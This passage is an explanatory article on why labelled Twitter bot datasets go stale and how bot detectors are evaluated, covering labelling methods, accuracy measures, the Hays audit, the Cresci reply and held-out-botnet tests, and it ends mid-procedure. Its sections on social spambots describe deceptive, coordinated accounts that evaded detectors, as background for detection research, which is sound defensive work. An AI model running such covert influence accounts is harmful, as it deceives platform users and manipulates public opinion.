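# Why labelled Twitter bot datasets go out of date, and what that means for testing detectors of AI-run influence accounts

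## What is a labelled bot dataset, and how is a detector tested on it?

A labelled bot dataset is a collection of social media accounts, each labelled "bot" or "human". Researchers use these datasets to train detectors, which are programs that score or classify accounts, and then to measure how often the detectors are right. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed scoring procedure, which lets different teams compare their detectors. Most of the older datasets come from Twitter (X since 2023) because it let outsiders gather public posts and profiles in bulk through its API, the interface through which one program requests data from another. Facebook would not share data on individual accounts, according to *Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter by Yang, Varol and colleagues.

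### What counts as a bot

A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. According to Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, researchers never agreed on a more precise definition. Computer scientists look at activity levels and the degree of automation, while social scientists look at political or social effects. The definition affects which accounts are labelled as bots. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, counted any account that consistently used automation during the month they watched it, so their bots include large media accounts such as CNN and BBC World. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, used the term only for fully automated accounts. A newspaper account that uses software to post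 headlines written by its editors would be a bot under Gilani's definition but probably not under Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's.

An influence account is one used covertly to shape opinion on behalf of an undisclosed operator. An AI-run account is one where a language model, or an agent built on one, chooses the posts and actions with little human input. Every AI-run account is a social bot, but an influence account may be run by a person.

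Everyday use of the word "bot" doesn't distinguish between four properties that an account can have in any combination. An account is automated if software does the posting, following or liking. It is AI-written if a language model writes its text. It is coordinated if it acts with other accounts as part of a shared plan, and deceptive if it hides who or what runs it.

The account @big_ben_clock, which tweets every hour in imitation of the London clock, is only automated. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) uses it as an example of a simple bot. Fake followers, which a seller runs and points at paying customers, are automated and deceptive and often follow one another, but they don't need to write anything. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) studied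 accounts that post machine-generated tweets and delete them in unison to push a keyword onto the trending list. Those accounts are automated, coordinated and deceptive. People can also coordinate without software, and Cresci warns that tightly organised groups of humans may look automated to a detector. If somebody asks a chatbot for a political post and pastes it under a false name, the account is AI-written and deceptive but run by hand. Automation can also be partial, as in the accounts the literature calls "cyborgs", which are humans with some help from software or software with some help from humans.

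A dataset with one bot-or-human column cannot hold all this. In practice the column records whichever property the labelling method happened to pick up.

### How researchers make a dataset

Researchers choose accounts, label them, and store data about each one. They can draw accounts from Twitter's live stream of public posts, take everybody who used a certain hashtag, or crawl follower links from a few seed accounts. In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues crawled outward from @NeurIPSConf, the account of a machine learning conference, until they had a million users.

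Researchers turn the stored data into features, which are measurable properties such as the number of followers, the age of the account or the average gap between posts. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, computed 1,150 features for each account, using up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. Other datasets keep far less data. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found two whose public copies held only account identifiers, so later users have to request the rest from Twitter.

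Labelling is the hard part, because nobody outside the operation knows for certain who or what runs an account. One early method was to attract bots with decoy accounts, known as honeypots. For the dataset now known as caverlee-2011, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, in *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011), ran 60 honeypots on Twitter for seven months and collected 36,000 candidate "content polluters". The honeypots posted meaningless messages, on the expectation that only other bots would follow them. The followers did turn out to be bots, and they commonly followed accounts at random to collect connections. The method therefore catches bots with that habit very well, but it would rarely catch a bot that picks its targets carefully.

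Buying bots removes some of the guesswork from labelling. A team at Indiana University paid several companies for followers and labelled the 1,088 accounts in the resulting dataset, vendor-purchased-2019, as bots. This is cheap (Cresci gives a price of 12 dollars per thousand followers), and the labels are hard to dispute, although strictly they show only that an account was for sale. But the method yields a narrow kind of bot, since a fake follower never has to hold a conversation.

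Manual annotation covers more kinds of account. To build gilani-2017, Gilani and colleagues collected 30 days of tweets in April 2016, grouped accounts into four bands by follower count, and had four undergraduates classify them as bots or humans over a month. The students saw each profile, summary figures, and a list of the apps that had posted for it, because certain apps reveal automation. All four reviewed every account and discussed disagreements when needed. They labelled 1,525 accounts as bots and 2,010 as humans, and were unanimous on 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on the band.

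Agreement was lower in a study by Varol and colleagues, who gave four volunteers examples but no precise instructions. Pairs of volunteers agreed on 75% of accounts, and their kappa was 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People can also agree and still be wrong. In an experiment that Cresci reports, tech-savvy social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. This is a serious problem for any benchmark that relies on human judgement, because its labels will be least accurate for the newer bots, which matter most.

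The dataset botwiki-2019 contains 698 accounts from botwiki.org, an archive of self-identified bots, such as those that post generative art. Its labels are about as reliable as labels get, and the accounts have no reason to imitate people. The dataset celebrity-2019 contains human accounts, all belonging to celebrities whose identity Twitter had verified. Its labels are less reliable than they seem, because Gilani and colleagues noticed that popular celebrities use bot-like tools to manage their fans.

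Other teams label accounts as bots when they seem coordinated. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes midterm-2018, a set of accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. The team identified bots by suspicious correlations in the accounts' creation and tweeting times, and identified humans by hand. Twitter later suspended most of the bots, which the team took as confirmation. Platforms can also supply labels directly. A takedown dataset consists of accounts that a platform removed, attributed to an influence operation and released for research.

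The two TwiBot datasets show how researchers label accounts in large numbers. *TwiBot-20* (2021) had five hired annotators judge each account and required four of the five to agree. It acknowledges that the annotators' answers are not reliable on their own, and it counted every verified account as human, whatever they had answered. For *TwiBot-22*, experts labelled only 1,000 accounts. Feng and colleagues then used eight hand-written rules and seven detection models to label the rest, discarded the 40% of each model's labels that were least certain, and trained a final classifier on a statistical combination of the remaining labels. The classifier agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the expert-labelled accounts that the team had set aside for checking. Nearly all of the million labels therefore came from a detector, so a new detector that works in a similar way may have an advantage when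 tested on them.

The table lists the main datasets. Copies of the same dataset differ in size, mostly because some accounts had disappeared before the copy was made, so the counts are approximate. Five of the rows come from Hays and colleagues. The rows for varol-2017 and for the datasets with only bots or only humans come from the inventories in the two 2019 papers by Yang and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Feng and colleagues.

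| Dataset | Year | Bots | Humans | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 2011 | 22,223 | 19,276 | Honeypots, with some manual checking |
| cresci-2015 | 2015 | 3,351 | 1,957 | Bought followers; humans who passed a CAPTCHA or a manual check |
| cresci-2017 | 2017 | 10,894 | 3,474 | Spam campaigns and bought followers; humans who answered a question |
| gilani-2017 | 2017 | 1,492 | 1,939 | Four student annotators |
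| varol-2017 | 2017 | 826 | 1,747 | Four volunteer annotators |
| midterm-2018 | 2018 | 42,446 | 8,092 | Correlated timestamps for bots, manual for humans |
| vendor-purchased-2019 | 2019 | 1,088 | 0 | Bought followers |
| botwiki-2019 | 2019 | 698 | 0 | Self-declared bots |
| celebrity-2019 | 2019 | 0 | 5,970 | Verified celebrities |
| TwiBot-20 | 2020 | 6,589 | 5,237 | Crowd annotators; verified accounts count as human |
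| TwiBot-22 | 2022 | 139,943 | 860,057 | 1,000 expert labels, extended by software |

### Training and testing

Most detectors are built by a training program that takes the features and labels from part of a dataset and looks for patterns that separate bots from humans. The most common method is the random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an account's features, such as whether it has more than 500 followers or is younger than a month, and ends in a vote. The account's score, between 0 and 1, is the share of trees that vote "bot".

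Researchers hold back some accounts for testing, because a detector's score on the accounts it learned from doesn't show how well it classifies new ones. Yang and colleagues report that a random forest separates bots from humans perfectly in each dataset when they train and test it on the same data. Feng and colleagues split each dataset at random in the proportions 7:2:1 for training, validation (tuning the detector's settings) and the final test. A common alternative is five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers cut the dataset into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until every part has served as the test, and average the results.

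Both procedures draw the test accounts from the same collection as the training accounts. If one honeypot caught every bot in the collection, it also caught every bot in the test. A held-out-botnet test is stricter. The researcher trains the detector on all but one of the botnets and tests it on the remaining one. This is closer to real use, where a detector has to classify accounts from new botnets that weren't in its training data.

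### The measures

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. The share of accounts that are bots, here 10%, is called the prevalence. The detector flags 80 of the bots and mistakenly flags 90 of the humans.

| | Detector answers "bot" | Detector answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actual bots | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 900 actual humans | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

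The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 0.89 |
| Recall | Share of bots that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that are bots | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.47 |
| False positive rate | Share of humans that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 |
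| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of bots and of humans classified correctly | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.85 |

The detector classifies 89% of the accounts correctly, but more than half of those it flags are human. Humans outnumber bots nine to one here, so even a small error rate among humans produces many false positives. If the same detector is tested on 500 bots and 500 humans, its precision rises to 0.89, while its recall, false positive rate and balanced accuracy stay the same. Precision measured on a benchmark with a roughly even mix is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where bots are scarce.

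Accuracy can also mislead when a dataset has far more bots than humans, or the reverse. The midterm-2018 set has 42,446 bots and 8,092 humans, so a program that always answers "bot" is right on 42,446 of 50,538 accounts, or 84%. Its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.91 because F1 ignores correctly classified humans. Only its false positive rate of 1 and its balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing, show that it can't tell bots from humans. Always answering "human" would likewise get high accuracy on a set made up mostly of humans. This is why Hays and colleagues report balanced accuracy alongside the two customary measures.

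All of these need a threshold, a score above which the detector calls an account a bot. AUC, the "area under the curve", does without one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human:

AUC = P(score of a random bot > score of a random human), with ties counting one half.

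An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the detector ranks humans as more bot-like than bots, which does happen when a detector trained on one dataset is tested on another. AUC does not depend on the proportion of bots in a dataset, so it is useful for comparing datasets, but for the same reason it does not show how many of the flagged accounts will be people.

### Botometer

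The best-known detector was Botometer, which a group at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Anyone could enter a Twitter account and get a score, which in the early versions came from a random forest with over 1,000 features. The group trained the first version on caverlee-2011 alone and added datasets with each later one. Davis, Varol and colleagues reported in *BotOrNot* (2016) that it had handled more than a million requests, and three years later Yang and colleagues reported over a quarter of a million a day. Social scientists adopted it as a standard tool, and the Pew Research Center used it for a 2018 study, which estimated that automated accounts posted two thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Botometer stopped scoring live accounts after Twitter ended free API access in 2023.

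Published evaluations of Botometer disagree sharply. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation for the fourth version. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots based on Botometer scores, and found no social bots among them. Definitions explain some of the disagreement, because Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate opinion, which excludes news feeds. But the two results are compatible even under one definition, because cross-validation measures how well a detector sorts accounts like those in its training data, in the same mix.

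### Four ways a dataset can fail

A collection artefact is a difference between the bot and human halves of a dataset that comes from how researchers gathered them. The botwiki set, for example, has no humans, so anyone training a detector on it has to add human accounts from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues added verified accounts and set the "verified" field to "false" for all of them, because a detector could otherwise have used that field to tell the halves apart without learning anything about automation. They could remove this giveaway because they knew about it. Hays and colleagues, who audited the benchmarks with very small decision trees, found similar giveaways in most of them.

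Behaviour drift is change over time in how bots or humans act, so that the patterns a detector has learned no longer hold. When Varol and colleagues trained a detector on the honeypot bots in caverlee-2011, it had an AUC of 0.95 in cross-validation. On accounts sampled from late 2015 onward and labelled by hand, the same detector had an AUC of 0.85. They attributed the drop to newer bots that were not in the training data. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in who labelled them and how, so the drop can't be attributed to drift alone.

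Label decay happens when a label that was right becomes wrong because the account has changed, for example when its owner abandons it or a spammer takes it over. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues rechecked 50 accounts that were labelled human in their training data but that their new detector classified as bots. Most of the old labels were no longer correct.

Record loss is the disappearance of accounts, posts or data fields from a dataset. Gilani's students labelled 3,535 accounts, but the copy Yang and colleagues could assemble by 2019 had 2,503. In May 2019 Twitter also stopped supplying a field that had been useful for detecting bots, which showed whether a user had switched on location tagging.

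A collection artefact is present in a dataset from the day of release, whereas drift, label decay and record loss build up afterwards. Adding fresh bots helps against drift, rechecking accounts corrects decayed labels, and keeping an archived copy guards against record loss. None of these removes a collection artefact, and a team that gathers new accounts in the old way will probably reproduce it.

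## Did high benchmark scores ever show that detectors could recognise bots?

A benchmark can go out of date only if its scores once showed that detectors could recognise bots. For five of the 11 datasets that Hays and colleagues audited, the best published accuracy was about 0.98 or higher. According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, the audit began by accident, when the MIT team needed to remove bots before studying how harmful information spreads. They ran an off-the-shelf model on a public dataset, got 99% accuracy at once, and assumed they had made a mistake. A second dataset gave much the same result.

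### How little it took to get a high score

Hays and colleagues trained very small decision trees on each dataset. A tree of depth one is a single yes-or-no question, and a tree of depth four applies at most four questions to any account. They gave each tree only the kinds of data that the best published detector for that dataset had used. Anyone can read the rule that such a small tree has learned, which is hardly possible with a neural network.

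The tree came within five percentage points of the published accuracy on seven of the ten datasets that had one. The largest gap, 22 points, was on rtbust-2019, a set of accounts that had retweeted Italian tweets. Its makers had identified the bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets. Hays and colleagues didn't have the timing data, and they suspect a simple rule would have worked there too. Accuracy overstates the tree's performance in at least one case. On yang-2013, which has ten humans for every bot, the tree's accuracy was 0.96 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.79.

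A rule that labels an account human if it has tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, is right for 98% of the accounts in cresci-2017. The best published model, a neural network that reads tweets, was close to perfect. The rule works because of how the human accounts were collected. In an earlier project on natural disasters, an automated account had replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for details. Those who answered were evidently human, and their accounts became the human half of cresci-2017. The bots came from spam campaigns and follower shops, and had no particular reason to mention earthquakes.

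On TwiBot-20, calling accounts human if Twitter had verified them and bots otherwise gave an accuracy of 0.82, five points below the best published detector. Two decisions by the dataset's makers probably made this rule so accurate. They crawled outward from well-known, verified users, who tend to follow one another, so they collected many verified accounts. They also counted every verified account as human, so none were dropped because annotators disagreed, as some other accounts were.

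In caverlee-2011, the main clue was the account's creation date. The honeypots began running in December 2009, and few of the spam accounts they caught had been created more than a month before then, probably because Twitter suspends active spammers quickly. A decision tree of depth two that used this date classified 91% of accounts correctly. Creation date is related to spam, since spammers' accounts are often young, but a fixed cut-off date is no use on accounts collected in a later year.

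### From one dataset to another

Hays and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on one dataset work on the others, as they should if these results mean that bots are easy to recognise. They used random forests and only four figures, which nearly all the datasets record: how many followers an account has, how many accounts it follows, how often it has tweeted, and how many user-made lists include it. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, most balanced accuracies were close to 0.5 and some were well below it. A score below 0.5 can arise when bots are very active and humans quiet in one dataset, but the reverse is true in the other.

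They then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one they had left out. This is similar to the held-out-botnet test but coarser, since one dataset may contain many botnets. The table shows the results alongside those of the small trees. Of the datasets in the table, feedback-2019 consists of accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified, and stock-2018 of accounts that tweeted heavily about shares. The bots in yang-2013 spread malicious links, and its humans are accounts from the same crawl that did not. Pan-2019 is largely a compilation of older sets.

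| Dataset | Depth of small tree | Accuracy of small tree | Points below best published accuracy | Forest's balanced accuracy on its training datasets | Forest's balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 22 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 3 | – | – |
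| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | – | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The second-last column is the baseline for measuring the loss, because the forests, with only four figures to go on, never scored near 0.98 even on familiar data. Their score fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for TwiBot-20, and from 0.76 to a barely-better-than-guessing 0.53 for rtbust-2019.

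The score of 0.84 on cresci-2017 is weak evidence that what the forests learned carried over to new data. Cresci-2017 shares its fake followers with cresci-2015, so leaving it out did not remove all of its bots from the training data, and the same research group gathered both sets. The 0.77 on midterm-2018 is harder to explain. Hays and colleagues also attribute it to a shared research group, but midterm-2018 comes from the Botometer group in Indiana and the two Cresci sets come from Italy, so some of what the forests learned may have carried over.

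The datasets contain different kinds of bot, so a detector of fake followers might reasonably miss spammers. The fourth version of Botometer therefore combines separate detectors for separate kinds. But the datasets also differ within a single kind of account. Hays and colleagues took accounts of one kind at a time and trained small decision trees to tell which dataset each had come from. For spammers from seven datasets, balanced accuracy was 0.75, where guessing would give 0.14. For fake followers from two datasets, a tree with a single split reached 0.94. Even for human accounts from six datasets, a tree reached 0.43, against 0.17 for guessing. Some of the clues were trivial, such as one group of spammers tweeting mostly in Italian.

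So a set of spammers in these benchmarks is a poor sample of spammers in general, but the test can't show why the sets differ. The two sets of fake followers appeared in 2015 and 2019, and they could differ because of the sellers, the way the researchers collected the accounts, or four years of change in the trade.

### The reply from the makers of the datasets

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues replied at length in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). The five authors had created the cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 datasets. Two members of the Botometer group joined them for a revised version (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which also responded to Gallwitz and Kreil.

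The most serious charge is feature leakage, which means giving a model information that it would not have in real use. According to Cresci and colleagues, the auditors knew the keyword behind the human half of cresci-2017 and fed it to their tree. Hays and colleagues describe a different order of events. They included every word in the tweets, training picked out "earthquake", and only afterwards did they look at the accounts to find out why. The neural network with the near-perfect score also learned from the tweets. There is a leak, then, but it is in the dataset, where any detector that reads tweets can exploit it. The revised version rests the charge on the verified badge instead and runs into the same difficulty, because the badge is an ordinary part of a Twitter profile. (The reply did correct one error of fact, about which disaster study had supplied the humans, and the auditors amended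 their paper.)

Cresci and colleagues also call the comparison unfair. A tree trained on one dataset can score well by relying on a quirk of that dataset, whereas a serious detector has to work in many settings, so equal scores don't make the two equally good. They are right about the detectors, and Hays and colleagues stress that their trees are not meant for finding bots. But if one question about earthquakes does nearly as well on cresci-2017 as a neural network, the network's score is no evidence that it has learned anything more general, even if it has.

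A fairer complaint is that the audit covered only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples. Others work without labels, for instance by looking for groups of accounts that act in coordination, and Cresci and colleagues are right that the audit doesn't support conclusions about those. It is unclear how much working without labels helps, since researchers still use the labels to score these detectors. Feng and colleagues re-implemented one group-based method, which Cresci's team had published in 2016 and which flags accounts that share long sequences of actions. It classified 33.5% of accounts in cresci-2017 correctly, whereas calling every account a bot would get about 76% right. The re-implementation may perform worse than the original, so this is only weak evidence against such methods.

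The 11 datasets are also old. They date from 2011 to 2020, and Cresci and colleagues wonder how useful it is to study accounts that are around ten years old. Yet Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of these datasets, 26 of them published since 2020. Researchers still rely on old datasets. The main dataset in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) is a set of 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts that circulates on GitHub. Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, tested language models on TwiBot-22 alone and took its labels as correct. The revised reply cites TwiBot-20 as an example of more recent and comprehensive datasets, but the audit had included it and found that the verified badge alone came within five points of the best published detector. Age did not cause the artefacts, since the word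 "earthquake" already separated the two halves of cresci-2017 when it was released.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a good dataset is possible. Bots come in botnets, which are groups of accounts that one operator creates and runs for one purpose, so any set of known bots will share some peculiarities. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots either, because operators hide them and their number is unknown. Cresci and colleagues conclude that the biases mostly reflect the nature of bots, and that the makers of the datasets are not to blame. This is convincing for the bot half of a dataset, and it means that no benchmark score can cover botnets that nobody has found. The argument is much weaker for the human half. The giveaways in cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20 were properties of the human accounts, and they came from avoidable choices, such as taking the humans from a study of earthquakes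 or labelling every verified account human.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cresci and colleagues accept that small decision trees can reveal bias in a dataset, and that supervised detectors transfer poorly to unfamiliar bots, which some of them had reported years earlier. They call bot detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem". Both sides want dataset creators to publish how they chose and labelled their accounts. The two sides disagree about how widely these problems affect the research. Cresci and colleagues point to studies whose findings matched later removals of accounts by the platforms, which is good evidence that researchers have sometimes found real bots. But those studies concern particular campaigns, and they don't make a high score on cresci-2017 better evidence that a detector can recognise bots.

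### Were the labels right to begin with?

The audit treated the labels as true because nothing better was available, but Gallwitz and Kreil doubt them. They note that the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from caverlee-2011, whose creators called the accounts content polluters and did not claim they were automated. Other accounts were labelled bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", a technique that human political activists use to gain followers quickly.

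Their main evidence comes from accounts flagged by a detector trained on such labels. In May 2019 they collected the followers of seven German political parties and took every 2,500th account that Botometer scored above a strict threshold, 109 in all. They read each account's tweets and exchanges with other users, and checked its posting times and the apps it had used. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a high bot score.

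For a second sample, Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 accounts from a list of bots shared by researchers who had studied tweets about vaccines. Eleven no longer existed, and 116 of the other 121 showed no sign of automation. Many of those 116 belonged to doctors and researchers posting under their own names. The remaining five were harmless, among them a feed of Dutch research jobs. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been false alarms. Cresci and colleagues object, with some justice, that the criteria shifted during the study, since Gallwitz and Kreil counted automated news feeds as human and treated suspended accounts inconsistently. But those shifts can't account for the 116 accounts that showed no sign of automation.

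Gallwitz and Kreil checked a detector's output and not the dataset behind it, so it is less certain what their findings imply about the labels. Wrong labels could have caused so many false alarms, but a detector trained on perfect labels could also produce them if bots were rare among the accounts it scored or if it had learned to treat inactivity as a sign of automation.

Gallwitz and Kreil also report that Botometer classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. The same detector still misclassified 17.7% of journalists at Reuters and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the Congress accounts had been added to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the near-perfect result was no evidence that the detector had got better at recognising people it hadn't seen before, and anyone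 who uses a fixed set of test accounts could face the same problem.

Annotators' own political views can also bias how they label political accounts. Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, asked 151 participants whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a bot. The researchers expected people to see ambiguous accounts as bots when they opposed the accounts' opinions, and found this in a subgroup of Twitter users. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's (2021) account of the study, participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, found that among 656 participants, Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, and Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans.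 *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American voters, also reports that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

None of these experiments examined the people who labelled the benchmark datasets, so they show that political bias could have affected the labels but don't measure how many are wrong. Checking that annotators agree, the usual safeguard, does little to reduce this risk because five people with the same political outlook can agree on the same wrong label. A detector trained on such labels would partly learn to recognise political opinions instead of bots.

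### TwiBot-22 and the problem of circular labels

The experts who labelled the first 1,000 accounts of TwiBot-22 were 17 researchers from the group that made the dataset, and five of them judged each account. Feng and colleagues trained the labelling models on 800 of these accounts and measured 90.5% agreement with the experts on the other 200. If that rate holds across the dataset, about 95,000 labels are wrong, in a dataset with about 140,000 accounts labelled as bots. The 90.5% figure may also be less impressive than it sounds, because 86% of accounts in the finished dataset are labelled "human". If the 200 accounts had a similar mix, a program that called every account human would have agreed with the experts about 86% of the time.

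The larger difficulty is that earlier kinds of detector helped to label all the other accounts, so the benchmark rewards agreement with those detectors even where they were wrong. The seven labelling models included three graph neural networks (GCN, GAT and R-GCN), which classify an account partly by the accounts it is linked to. If all seven models miss a certain kind of bot, the dataset records those bots as humans. A new detector that catches them then loses marks for false positives, while one that also misses them loses none.

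The published results fit this suspicion. Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors, and the three most accurate on TwiBot-22 were BotRGCN (79.7%), GAT (79.5%) and GCN (78.4%). BotRGCN uses R-GCN, so these three detectors used the same kinds of network that had helped to make the labels. On TwiBot-20, which people had labelled, a different graph network called HGT came first with 86.9%, while GCN scored 77.5%. On TwiBot-22, HGT scored 74.9%, lower than GCN.

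Feng and colleagues take the results as a sign that graph-based detectors are generally more effective. They may well be, but graph networks helped to make the labels, so high scores on those labels are weak evidence for it. Circular labels are one possible reason for the reversal, though the two datasets also differ in size and in the links they record. The top scores are also not especially high, given that one detector, which looks only at usernames, flagged almost no bots and was still right on 70.6% of accounts.

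At least one later dataset used a similar method. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) used 315 human annotators, who each labelled 1,000 accounts and agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.43). Four detectors that had passed an accuracy threshold of 80% then labelled accounts automatically, and together they were right on 85% of test accounts. A human expert rechecked 100 of these automatic labels and agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.74).

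### Why a low score today is not simply a sign of age

Suppose a detector once scored 0.98 on cresci-2017 and now scores 0.60 on freshly labelled accounts. Behaviour drift can explain only the part of the drop that remains after other causes are accounted for. Some of the 0.98 may have come from a clue found only in cresci-2017, and the detector would have lost that part of its score even on different accounts collected in the same week. The new annotators may also define bots differently or make different mistakes.

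The leave-one-out results give some idea of how badly detectors can perform even without ageing. When Hays and colleagues left out rtbust-2019, the training data still included midterm-2018, feedback-2019 and TwiBot-20, all published within about a year of it, but balanced accuracy was only 0.53. When they left out gilani-2017, the training data included cresci-2017, from the same year, and balanced accuracy was 0.52. Caverlee-2011 is the oldest dataset, so the forest tested on it was trained entirely on later ones, and it scored 0.57. Publication dates are a rough guide to when the accounts were active, and richer features might have narrowed the gaps. Even so, detectors failed on collections similar in age to their training data, and on older accounts as well as newer ones.

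Artefacts and ageing can also combine. A detector that relied on the verified badge would fail once the platform changed who could get one, and its falling score would look like evidence that bots had become cleverer. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher would need two sets of accounts gathered and labelled in the same way some years apart. The closest the audited datasets come is a pair of fake-follower sets from 2015 and 2019, but those came from different teams and sellers.

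## How much do detectors lose when they meet bots they were not trained on?

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) reported that some operators had begun to build Twitter bots that pass for people, and described three such botnets they had found. A marketing firm ran the first, which had almost 1,000 accounts, for a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts used stolen photos and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations or songs a day. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes. The second botnet promoted Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists, and the third advertised products on Amazon. Cresci and colleagues called these accounts social spambots and compared them with bought followers and with "traditional" spambots, which repeatedly post scam links or job advertisements.

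In this study, people recognised 91% of the older bots and 24% of the newer ones. The team recruited 247 people online and had three of them judge each account, with the majority deciding. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because participants first had to pass a test in which all the bots were traditional spambots, which screened out people who were bad at recognising the older sort. Among the newer bots, people recognised 8% of the Rome retweeters but 51% of the Amazon advertisers.

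Cresci and colleagues concluded that Twitter's suspensions depend on what an account does, not on how old it is. Overall, Twitter had suspended about 4% of the social spambots and 59% of the older types, but 2,462 of the 2,647 suspended accounts of the older types were bought followers. Twitter had suspended only 8.6% of 1,000 traditional spambots with an average creation year of 2009, compared with 99 of 100 scam accounts from around 2014.

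They also ran five detectors on the Rome and Amazon botnets. The table gives only recall, because the published precision figures don't fit test sets that were supposedly half bots and half humans.

| Detector | Recall on Rome retweeters | Recall on Amazon advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, the first version of Botometer | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| A 2013 classifier designed for evolving spambots | 0.17 | 0.41 |
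| Clustering of accounts, mostly by the text of their tweets | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Clustering by shared habits with links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Digital DNA" | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The first two detectors learn from labelled examples and judge accounts one at a time, while the other three need no labels and compare accounts with one another. Digital DNA, the method from Cresci's team that later did so badly in Feng and colleagues' re-implementation, writes each account's actions as a string of letters and compares the strings. Each test set here contained a single botnet, which helped it. The team had also labelled the bots by comparing timelines for similar behaviour, so a detector that looks for similar behaviour should do well on those labels.

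"New" is also a loose description of the social spambots, which differed from traditional spambots in design rather than age. The average account creation year was 2011 for the Amazon advertisers, 2012 for the Rome retweeters and 2014 for the Talnts promoters. Averages for the traditional spambot groups ranged from 2009 to 2014.

### Leaving one botnet out

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, turned the problem into a standard procedure. (The name stands for "leave one botnet out", and this is the held-out-botnet test.) They gathered about 20 groups of bots, over 1.5 million accounts in all. For the humans they started from one real user and followed the chain of accounts that user followed for up to four steps, on the assumption that people seldom follow bots. The detector used 30 ordinary features, such as follower counts, tweet length and the number of apps an account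 posts from. Some groups were thousands of times larger than others, so the main version of the test gives each group the same weight:

1. Draw 500 accounts at random from every bot group that has at least 500, and add as many humans as there are bots in total.
2. Train a detector on 70% of these accounts and keep 30% for testing.
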